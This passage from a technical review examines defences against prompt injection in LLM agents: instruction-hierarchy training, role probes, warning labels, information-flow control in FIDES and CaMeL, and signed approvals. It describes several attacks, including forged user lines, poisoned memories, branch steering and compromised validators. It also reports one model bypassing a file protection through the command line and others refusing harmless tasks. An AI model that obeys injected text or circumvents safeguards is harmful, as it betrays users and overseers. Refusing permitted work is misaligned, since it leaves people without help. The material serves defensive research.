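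*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Each role's instructions apply unless they conflict with those of a higher role. If a shop's system message forbids refunds above $50, a customer can still get an answer in Spanish by asking for one, but can't get an $80 refund.

Read literally, the rule has a gap. A courier's note might tell the agent to send the customer's address to a stranger, and that instruction may not conflict with anything the shop or the customer wrote. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model to ignore every instruction in a tool result.

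For the newer training, Guo and colleagues used simple tasks, such as answering only "yes" or "no", and short programs that checked whether each reply obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. A second model kept writing new attacks on the latest version of the model in training. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on an internal prompt-injection test rose from 44% to 100%. Its chat quality fell slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 71% to 66%.

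Human attackers who could keep revising their attempts, with a bounty for success, did better than the fixed tests suggest. They beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. Only about one attempt in 250 worked against the trained model, but the attackers made 52 attempts per task on average. When a second model also checked the replies, they succeeded on 7.1% of tasks.

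Another training method gets large gains from examples that look nothing like normal use. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,544 pairs of messages in which each message asks the model to process the other. The system message might ask the model to put the user's message in tags, while the user's message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. To answer correctly, the model must treat the user's instruction purely as text to process.

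Chen and colleagues measured a model's performance under conflict as a share of its performance without conflict. Training raised this share by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B, with little change on ordinary tasks. But they did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models, and the human attackers in OpenAI's study show how much adaptation can matter.

### What the role probes measured

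Behavioural tests can't show whether a model resists an attack because it recognises that the text came from a tool or because the text resembles attacks from its training. To find out, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined the models' internals in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026).

The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe to predict the tag. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag itself. Training on real conversations would have made the probe hard to interpret, because user text there has both a user tag and a user's style. For each token of new text, the probe gives a probability for every role, and the paper calls the probability of the user role "Userness".

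The researchers first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% on the reasoning role with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with user tags around the whole conversation. The writing style produced the same internal pattern as the reasoning tag, even when that tag was missing or replaced.

They then put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains text that reads like a user's command. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. If the tags controlled how models represent text, Userness should have fallen to about zero.

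To connect this to behaviour, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden request to send out a private file. The request was always the same, but the text around it varied in its formatting and in what it said about the source. In the group of trials with the lowest Userness, 2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 70% in the highest. The probes gave these scores before the model had written a word. (The researchers also built an attack of their own on this weakness, which worked about 60% of the time on models that resisted standard attacks.)

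The paper concludes that current models resist prompt injection mostly by remembering known attacks. I think it has stronger evidence for role confusion than for this conclusion. The probes show that style can outweigh tags, but they don't show how models recognise the attacks they resist. The trials also varied Userness only indirectly, by changing the surrounding text, and those changes may have made the request more persuasive in other ways. That explanation is less likely because the relationship held even among templates that all attributed the request to the user. All four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the largest models may behave differently.

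### Style, formatting and position

Later studies suggest that style is one of several cues. Edelman and colleagues showed models conversations with either misleading content or misleading formatting and asked who had sent a passage. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong when the content was misleading but failed when the formatting was, while GPT-5.4 was wrong more often with misleading content.

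Text that imitated both a user's style and the formatting of a user's message worked on every model tested. In AgentDojo's simulated workplace, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the harmful tasks when the user asked for them directly and 29.7% when the imitated request was in a tool result, so it was about as likely to obey the imitation as the real user. The test somewhat favored the attacker because it let any characters through, while many real tools would filter or escape some.

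When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, it remained almost as easy to mislead with formatting, and training it on formatting did not protect it against misleading content. This could explain how a model can score well on known injections and fail on a new kind.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the effect of the role tag from that of the words describing a source. They gave 14 open-weight models harmless but incompatible instructions, such as different naming styles for the same field, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to write a file, the models followed an operator's policy less often when it was at the start of the real system message than when the same labelled text was at the start of a user message. The gap appeared in all 26 model configurations and ranged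 from 6 to 49 percentage points. When one message contained two conflicting lines, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose training included the hierarchy, usually followed the operator's policy when it came first, while the Qwen models usually followed a later instruction. By Laddha and colleagues' keyword count, at most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

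Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found that models can hold accurate information about roles. Their prompts told a model either to carry out a command or to summarise a note that contained it. A probe distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the formatting gave no useful clue. But role information can be present in a network without affecting the model's choices. In Qwen-2.5-7B, altering the role signal in the earlier layers never changed which tool the model chose, while altering it in later layers changed 82% to 98% of choices. These were small, older models, and the difference in role came from the user's wording, not from role tags, so the result doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues.

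### Warning labels on messages between agents

A developer can't change how a hosted model represents role tags, but can add a warning in plain words. Han tested such warnings on messages between agents. A weak label said only that the message had arrived through the inter-agent channel. A strong label also named the sender, called the message untrusted, and told the model not to follow instructions embedded in it or reveal secrets. A matching statement in the system prompt reinforced the strong label.

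Half of the malicious messages also contained a forged line claiming they came directly from the user. Combined with the two label strengths, this made four conditions. Han ran each condition 20 times on every combination of three agent programs and five models from Chinese companies, for 1,200 runs in total. The table gives the share of runs in which the model did not refuse the malicious request.

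| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Weak label, forged source | Strong label, forged source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 86% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 49% | 52% |
| Hermes | Not tested | 72% | 34% | 71% | 52% |

Though only a few sentences long, the strong label cut compliance by 56 percentage points in OpenClaw and 61 in Claude Code when nobody forged the source. In Claude Code, a line forging the source undid much of this effect, and the strong label then did no better than the weak one. In OpenClaw, the forged line did not significantly change the strong label's effect.

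Across all runs, forgery multiplied the odds of compliance by a factor 2.1 times as large under the strong label as under the weak one (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.0). Forgery clearly reduced the strong label's benefit, but by how much is uncertain.

Compliance also varied by model. With a strong label and no forgery, two of the five models never complied, while Kimi K2.7 Code complied 62% of the time. A developer who tested a label on one model would learn little about its effect on another.

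Stored memories had an even larger effect. In 320 further runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Han gave the agent a memory of a similar task that had either succeeded or failed. Without a memory, the model complied in 40% of runs. A memory of success raised this to 81%, and a memory of failure cut it to 6%. With both memories, the rate was just over 40%, regardless of which came first. Even with the strong label in Claude Code, a memory of success raised compliance from 10% to 80%.

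Compliance differed by 75 points between the two memories. Replacing the weak label with the strong one had cut the same model's compliance by 67 points, so the effect of memory was only modestly larger than that of labels. The memories also had no warning label. In Han's earlier work, the model always refused when a memory of success had an "untrusted" label.

### Harmless tasks and the limits of the study

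Another 480 runs tested how the strong label affects harmless requests from the other agent. OpenClaw completed every task, though reading a file and sending back a summary took 13 to 19 seconds longer. In Claude Code, most models still completed the reading task, but GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 100% to 75%.

Registering a harmless calculator tool caused more trouble in Claude Code. GLM-5.3 went from completing every run to refusing every run. DeepSeek V4 Pro's completion rate fell from 95% to 15%, mostly because Claude Code's protection for sensitive files stopped it. MiniMax-M3 still completed every run, but in several it used the command line to get around that protection.

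GLM's refusals are understandable, because the label says not to follow instructions in the message, and a legitimate task from another agent is also an instruction. A label on the whole message can't distinguish the task the agent should do from a request it should refuse.

The study has one author, and nobody appears to have repeated it. It used only one family of attacks, and the attacker didn't adapt to the labels. The model that carried out the attacks also judged the results, although people settled the 7.6% of cases where its two judgements differed.

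The drops of 56 and 61 points are also uncertain, because Han measured the unlabelled condition on different days from the labelled ones. When Han compared no label with the weak label on the same day, the drops were 10 and 17 points, neither statistically significant, compared with 15 and 32 in the main results. Han didn't run a same-day comparison for the strong label, so the direction of its effect is better established than the size.

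The strong label also combined several things, and the design can't show which of them worked. Liao and colleagues changed only the authority of a source and saw little effect, so the direct orders in Han's label may have mattered more than its information about the message's source. The sender's name also differed between systems, "user" in OpenClaw and "remote-agent" in Claude Code, which might help explain why a forged claim to be the user worked in one but not the other.

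### Persuasion and enforcement

Ye and colleagues found that a role tag had little influence on how models represented text, while Han found that a label prevented most of the harmful compliance. The results are compatible because Han's label consisted of sentences, which can influence a model even when tags don't. In Ye and colleagues' trials, a plain statement about who had written a request changed how the model represented it. A stranger can also write such sentences, so a label in the prompt is evidence that the model weighs against everything else there, including forged claims and old memories. Training on the hierarchy can give the developer's side more weight, but the outcome still depends on the model's judgment.

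Even when a label works well, an attacker's overall chance of success grows with repeated attempts. Malicious messages succeeded 13% of the time against Claude Code with a strong label. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent five messages at that rate would have about an even chance that at least one worked. Rewording the messages between attempts might improve those odds.

Persuasive wording has no effect on a guardrail in ordinary code. No wording in an email would get an unknown sender past the shop's refund gate, as long as the sender label is right. Han's 1,200 runs provide some evidence of what such controls add. The model failed to refuse in 591 runs, and safeguards in the agent software then stopped 234 of those, or about 40%. But the safeguards have to cover every route. MiniMax-M3, for example, went around the file protection.

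Warning labels are still worth using where a mistake would do little harm or where code can't make the decision. For example, code can check whether a message came from another agent, but it often can't determine whether the request is reasonable. The developer should test the label on harmless tasks as well as attacks, with the same model and agent program that the product will use.

Role probes may help check whether a model represents the role of each passage correctly. The serving software has a record of every passage's true role, so it can raise an alarm if a probe indicates that the model represents part of a tool result as user text. Edelman and colleagues trained such probes on conversations made of random tokens, and the probes separated clean conversations from successful imitations almost perfectly. Asking the model who wrote each passage was less reliable, because an attacker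 could include an instruction to answer falsely.

Probes were less successful in an independent attempt with a different setup. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted Ye and colleagues' earlier probes to a Qwen and a Gemma model and reported AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82, in a test it describes as exploratory. Probes also need access to the model's activations, so the shop would have to rely on its model provider to run them. And probes can't detect an injection that doesn't imitate another role, such as a false refund amount in an otherwise ordinary email.

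## Labels tracked and enforced by code in FIDES and CaMeL

A warning label in a prompt works only when the model acts on it. Two designs from 2025, Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, use ordinary code to enforce labels instead. The code labels the data an agent handles and everything derived from it, then checks those labels before each tool call. A prompt injection can still cause the model to request a harmful action, but the code blocks it if the labels and policies are correct.

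### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists call this kind of label tracking information-flow control, which dates to the 1970s. In 1976, Dorothy Denning described security labels as a lattice, a set of labels ordered from less to more restricted in which any two have a single least restrictive label that covers both. If a program combines a public document with a secret one, the result is labeled "secret".

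In the same decade, Kenneth Biba of MITRE applied similar rules to integrity. In Biba's strict model, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself, so less trustworthy data can't influence more trustworthy data. A looser variant lets the program read anything but lowers the program's trust level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced FIDES, use both kinds of label. Each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and has a set *R* of people who may read it. For an output that depends on *n* inputs, the propagation rule is:

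integrity(output) = untrusted if any input is untrusted, otherwise trusted

readers(output) = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

The output gets the lowest integrity among its inputs and keeps all their confidentiality restrictions. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. In the simplest version, the code can't determine which parts of the conversation influenced the model's next reply, so it counts everything so far as an input.

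The paper gives two basic policies that use these labels:

1. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the data that led to it is trusted.
2. A message may go out only if all its recipients are authorised readers of its contents.

### A refund email, step by step

Suppose an employee of the online shop asks the agent to answer a customer's email about a refund. The agent reads the email, then the internal sheet of refund limits, and tries to reply.

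| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Employee makes the request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| Agent reads the email | Untrusted, customer and staff | Untrusted, customer and staff |
| Agent reads the refund sheet | Trusted, staff only | Untrusted, staff only |

The reply breaks both policies because the conversation that led to it contains untrusted text and the customer isn't a permitted reader. A message to a colleague would satisfy the second policy but still break the first. If the agent had read only the sheet, it could have written to the colleague but not to the customer.

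These refusals happen even without an attack. The email could be an honest complaint, and the reply might say only that a refund is on its way. The code would still refuse, because it never looks at the wording. An agent that always worked this way would be nearly useless for support email.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

FIDES avoids many of these refusals by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's conversation. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the code fills in the contents.

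The agent could forward the customer's email to a colleague this way without reading it. The body of the message would be untrusted, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient would come from trusted data, and a policy can allow that combination.

For most tasks, a model has to read the text. FIDES gives that job to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, an arrangement Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The quarantined model could draft the reply to the customer, and FIDES would store the draft as another untrusted variable. The main model could then send it, as long as the draft didn't draw on the refund sheet. An injection in the email can still spoil the draft. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an email tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary.

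When the main model needs to learn something about the text before choosing its next step, the quarantined model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, or one choice from a list. FIDES records this form in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting an untrusted sentence. This is a kind of endorsement, based on the idea that a single bit is too small to carry an injected instruction.

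### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, so far only for Python. Each content item can carry an integrity label and a confidentiality label of public, private, or user identity (which covers credentials and personal data). Before each tool call, the framework compares the conversation's label with the tool's settings, which include whether the tool accepts untrusted context and the highest confidentiality level it may handle.

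Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An outsider submits a report with hidden instructions to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so marks the conversation as private. The commenting tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment. A tool that changes files cannot run while untrusted text is in the conversation.

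Developers can set the framework to ask a person for approval instead of blocking, or only to log what it would have blocked. Logging helps them count false alarms before they turn enforcement on. The framework hides untrusted results in variables by default. If a developer turns that off, the main model reads the raw text and only the checks on tools remain.

The framework treats output from an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is true for integrity, but it fails open for confidentiality. If the shop's developer forgot to label the tool that opens the refund sheet, the framework would treat the refund limits as public. A shop that handles private records would do better to change the confidentiality default to "private".

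A developer can also declare that everything a tool returns is trusted, which overrides the labels of the tool's inputs. Microsoft intends such declarations for tools that fetch data. On a translation tool, the same declaration would label the translation of a stranger's email as trusted.

### CaMeL's plan

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, has the agent plan the whole task before it reads any outside data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process:

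1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. These records are the "capabilities" in the name.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, its inputs and their records, then allows or denies the call.

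In the shop, the plan might be to fetch the email, extract the order number, look up the order and refund the account on record. A hostile email could supply the wrong order number, but it couldn't add a step that sends out the customer list. To protect the payment, a policy could require that the account number come from the order record, not the email. Without policies like this, false values can still pass through a correct plan, as some forged fields did in Choi and colleagues' tests.

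FIDES chooses one action at a time, so each choice can depend on earlier results. CaMeL's planner can't adapt this way, so it has to write branches in advance for the situations it expects. Outside data can then influence which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and studies it in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen.

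These agents need much longer plans, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. Most plans for browsing the web include a branch for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to an attacker's site. Policies are hard to apply because the effect of "click at this point" depends on what is on the screen. The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction.

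### What FIDES achieved in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in AgentDojo. The completion rates below are averages across AgentDojo's four workplaces, and the attack counts leave out cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label policies | 0 | 42% |
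| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped the attacks whether or not the agent hid any text. Hiding text raised task completion from 42% to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16 percentage points. The paper's headline claim that FIDES completes more tasks than a basic agent refers to these comparisons, in which both agents enforce the policies. With GPT-4o, FIDES's completion rate was about 34 points lower than that of an agent with no protection.

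AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but the researchers reported zero. They discounted scored successes where the code had blocked the tool, where the policy allowed the action (some Slack messages, for instance), or where the attack had only altered some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke a policy, but an attacker might still be satisfied with something the policies permit. The tested version left out the restricted yes-or-no answers because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

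### CaMeL's results and the cost in completed tasks

According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Other researchers later found similar security but a much lower completion rate. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of the released code in June 2026. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

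Part of the gap may come from how well the tools were documented. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add such descriptions to every tool to get reasonable results, and they note that CaMeL's original tests also included them. The choice of model also matters. On a benchmark of professional tasks divided among several agents, CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

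Stronger models also make it harder to see what CaMeL adds. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' security test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence. They warn that this may be because the benchmark's attacks are familiar, not because the model is immune to attacks in general. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) supports that caution. The old AgentDojo attacks it selected never worked on a recent model, even when it had no defence, while newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time.

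CaMeL cut the attack success rate to 2.5%, the lowest of any defence in the study, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injected text, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. Every reported figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two attacks. PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an assistant that can do little harm, but not for an agent that makes large payments, because an attacker can keep rewording an injection until a filter misses it.

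### Labels lost between agents, and plans checked in advance

CaMeL can fail when one agent delegates to another, even if each is protected on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, had them summarised, and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. The coordinator included the summary in its written instruction. Because the third agent treats the coordinator as its user, its planner trusted the whole instruction, including an injection that someone had planted in the database. The applicants' details then went to an outside address as well as to the colleague. OpenClaw had a similar flaw when it stored messages from other sessions as if the user had typed them.

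The repair gives each request two channels. One carries the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries data that the receiving planner can't see. The interpreter enforces the separation and passes each value along with a record of its source. Across five models, average attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with separately protected agents, and to zero with the repair. On the professional tasks, the repair lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

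CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before it runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and tests the map against rules about the order of steps, such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". If some path breaks a rule, the software sends that path back to the planner and requests a new plan. This avoids blocking an agent at the last step of a long task. The check has to allow for loops running any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans. It also assumes that the source labels its rules refer to are correct.

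### When the labels are wrong

If the shop's gateway marked a stranger's email as trusted, both systems would enforce their rules correctly, but on a wrong label. FIDES wouldn't hide the email, so the main model would read it, and the email wouldn't lower the conversation's trust level. CaMeL's planner still wouldn't see the email, but a policy that accepts account numbers only from trusted sources would accept the stranger's.

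FIDES's tests could not have revealed this weakness because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This tests enforcement cleanly, but developers don't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, from July 2026, measured the effect of bad labels, though on a different defence. That defence labels each action by risk and ranks the authority behind each stored memory, from unknown and external sources up to the user's history and then the user's explicit confirmation. An agent may read something based on an external source, but it needs the user's explicit confirmation to buy, send or delete. The researchers damaged these labels in 726 recorded tasks, 629 of them malicious.

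| Damage to the labels | Successful attacks | Harmless actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of provenance labels missing | 0% | 89% |
| 20% of provenance labels missing | 0% | 81% |
| 20% of confirmation labels missing | 0% | 78% |
| 10% of external sources relabelled as user history | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels lowered to "read-only" | 11.2% | 100% |

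Missing labels only led the guardrail to block some harmless actions, while the danger of false labels depended on which field was wrong. Relabelling external sources as user history let no attacks through, because a risky action also needed a confirmation. Forging a confirmation met that requirement, and lowering the risk label removed it. In both cases the decision depended on a single field, and the share of attacks that succeeded was close to the share of labels that were false. An attacker who could choose which labels to falsify would presumably succeed more often.

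The paper recommends keeping labels in logs that software can add to but not rewrite, and tying each confirmation to a particular action and target.

*Causality Laundering*, published in April 2026, acknowledges that its agent defence also depends on accurate labels. In one of its examples, a contact record has a trusted name but an email address that came from outside. Separate labels let the software block a message to that address, but tracking individual fields adds nothing if the developer gives the whole record one label.

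Some information never gets a label. When the code refuses to open a protected file, it returns no data to label, but the agent may learn from the refusal that the file exists and tell an outsider. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, not what someone could infer from the agent's choices. *Causality Laundering* proposes treating the next tool call after a refusal as possibly influenced by it. This blocked the leak in the paper's one test of the problem, but it would also stop harmless calls that follow a refusal.

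### Labels that spread too far

The usual complaint about information-flow control is that everything ends up untrusted. Microsoft lists this among FIDES's current limitations. When the model reads an untrusted bug report directly, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report.

Hiding text in variables works well when the agent can choose its steps without knowing what the text says. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks on this basis and found that the agent had to choose its steps from the data in 5% of the office tasks, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES refuses the resulting payment by design. A better propagation rule wouldn't help, because the user wants the agent to act on a document that someone else may have written, and somebody has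 to decide whether that document is genuine.

Other researchers have tried to work out which messages influenced a model's answer and to base the answer's label only on the labels of those messages. This would allow more tasks, but the label would depend on an estimate of influence, and attackers would have a reason to manipulate that estimate.

### The cost of writing policies

Someone has to label every source of data and write a rule for every tool. Models can't yet write the rules reliably, since one system that Wang and colleagues cite missed nearly 30% of the rules it needed. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to accumulate duplicate and inconsistent policies.

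The work can be smaller than this suggests. FIDES's tests used three general policies for all four workplaces, and the Agent Framework needs only a setting or two for each tool. Developers choose those settings, so Wang and colleagues' point that labels don't match how users think about data applies less here. But simple settings are crude. If the shop's refund tool is set to reject all untrusted context, an agent that reads customers' emails directly can never pay a refund.

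Tallam and Miller suggest matching the strictness of checks to the possible harm, with light checks on reading, a quick confirmation for changes inside the user's own files, and full checks on anything irreversible. This seems sensible, though they didn't test it on CaMeL. CaMeL also gives some protection without any policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies in their experiments, and the fixed plans alone stopped nearly every attack. However, a fixed plan can't protect the values that pass through it, such as the amount of a payment.

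### Raising trust safely

Both other problems would be easier if software could safely endorse more data, but it is hard to find a checker that attackers can't manipulate. Costa and colleagues mention raising a document's label after an injection classifier has passed it. This would allow more tasks, but the guarantee would be no stronger than the classifier, and they warn against diluting the guarantee too far.

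FIDES's yes-or-no answers limit how much information an outsider can pass to the agent, but the answers can still be false. If the agent asks "did the kettle arrive broken?" and pays a refund on "yes", a dishonest customer needs only that one bit to get the money. The limit also applies to each answer separately. FIDES's rule for combining labels gives two yes-or-no answers the same label as one, even though 20 answers together can convey any of about a million messages. A developer could cap the number of such answers in a run.

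Ordinary code is safer for checks it can perform. The shop can confirm that a tracking number exists in the courier's records, but no short program can determine whether a complaint is honest, so that judgment falls to a person. The Agent Framework can request approval when a call breaks a policy, and it shows the tool's name and the label that caused the problem. An employee would see the same notice, "refund tool, untrusted context", for an honest customer and for a thief. To tell them apart, the employee would need to see the order, the amount and the receiving account.

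## Signed approvals and second checks between agents

When one agent reviews a task and another carries it out, the approval passed between them is also a label. If it is only text, like the warning labels Han added to messages between agents, anyone who can write to the channel can forge it. A cryptographic signature makes forgery much harder, but a stage that acts on any validly signed approval still depends on a single field.

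### A pipeline with a compromised reviewer

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested how far a false approval gets in a chain of four agents. The supervisor is an ordinary program that passes each task along in a fixed order. The researcher fetches and summarises documents, the validator approves or rejects the task, and only the executor can act. The researcher and the validator use the same language model. The executor's tools work on a sandboxed set of 1,000 Enron email records, so the team could check whether an action happened.

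Before it acts, the executor can verify a signed, single-use token from the validator that names one task and the data it covers. It can also look up the action in a separate policy that doesn't depend on the validator's assessment or the retrieved documents.

The test used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, under three conditions. The first, honest condition had no tampering. In the second, a compromised validator approved every task without review, and its tokens were valid because it held the signing key. In the third, the validator was honest, but a document from the researcher's source falsely stated that the task already had approval. The table gives the results for the two attacks.

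| Attack | Safeguards in use | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised validator | None | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | Token only | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | Policy only | 0% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | Token and policy | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a source | None | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a source | Token and policy | 0% | 49.1% |
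| False approval in a source | Token, policy and a filter for false approvals | 0% | 7.4% |

The token made no difference against the compromised validator, where all the protection came from the policy. The token should prevent forgery and reuse by an attacker without the key, but Safin and colleagues did not test this.

The policy's perfect score needs careful interpretation because the first version of the policy copied the answer key, so it could show only that the executor obeys its policy. The researchers then wrote a list of permitted actions without using the answers. It agreed with the answer key on all 60 tasks, and again no unsafe action got through. But the researchers also wrote the tasks, and a policy that good would make the validator unnecessary. In the shop, a policy can allow refunds on customers' orders up to a limit, but it can't determine whether this customer's kettle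 arrived broken. The validator's judgment may be the only check on that.

The false approval in a source never led to an unsafe action, even with no safeguards. The claim was so blatant that the validator treated it as suspicious and also rejected about half of the safe tasks. This condition is therefore weak evidence of whether the safeguards would contain a validator that had accepted the claim. The safeguards also didn't cause the fall in rejections of safe tasks from 59.3% to 49.1%, because they can only refuse actions, not reverse a rejection. The researchers attribute the fall to variation in the validator's judgment.

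The filter in the last row is an extra call to the same model that deletes claims of earlier approval before the validator reads the summary. It recovered most of the safe tasks. The validator then wrongly approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), and the policy stopped all three. These are the study's only evidence of the policy catching an honest reviewer's mistakes.

### What a signature proves

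According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a digital signature assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody changed it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature to show a third party who made it. The tokens in the pipeline study can't be used to show a third party who made them. They use a message authentication code, in which the same secret key both creates and checks the code, so an auditor couldn't rule out that the executor had made the token itself.

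The signature covers only what the signed text contains. If the shop's validator signed "refund approved", someone could attach that approval to any refund. If it signed "refund $40 on this order, once", the approval would be useless for anything else. Neither version is evidence that the refund was right, or that the validator was working properly when it signed.

Payment systems for agents face the same limitation. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an agent prove to a merchant that its user authorised a purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the contents of the checkout, and the user's signed approval includes a hash of them, so nobody can use the approval for a different basket. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires verification in deterministic code, which always gives the same result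 for the same input. If the user will be away, they can sign limits beforehand. The agent then signs the final purchase, and the merchant and the payment provider check it against those limits, much as the executor checked actions against its policy.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, point out that AP2's signatures bind the transaction but not the decision that produced it. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, similarly conclude that a valid signature doesn't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone manipulated what the agent read before the signing. Aviv and colleagues also require each party to check signatures and limits itself rather than trust another party's word. These checks catch a $300 kettle when the user's limit was $40, but not a bad kettle at $35.

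### Genuine signatures on malicious software

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a maker of web-development tools, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages. The SLSA project, which sets standards for recording how software was built, explains in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) that the TanStack files carried genuine signed records. The records named the correct source repository and build process because the attackers' code had got inside the real release pipeline and used its signing identity. A customer who checked that the software came from the expected builder would have accepted it.

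The main remedy is to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing credentials where no build can reach them. SLSA also describes checks that draw on other evidence. Both build runs that published malicious files had failed, so an alert on releases from failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes. Independent organisations can also rebuild a package from the same source on their own machines and compare the results. Where builds are reproducible, anything a compromised pipeline added would show up as a difference. But a rebuild wouldn't expose malicious code in the source itself, because both builds would contain it.

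### Checks that fail together

As with Copilot's labels and content classifier, a second check helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. In the pipeline study, the token came from the validator, so it could not catch the validator's errors. The policy could, because the validator controlled neither the proposed action nor the list of permitted actions.

Adding more models is a tempting way to get a second opinion, but they may repeat one another's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of short texts relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of effectively independent votes is

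*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

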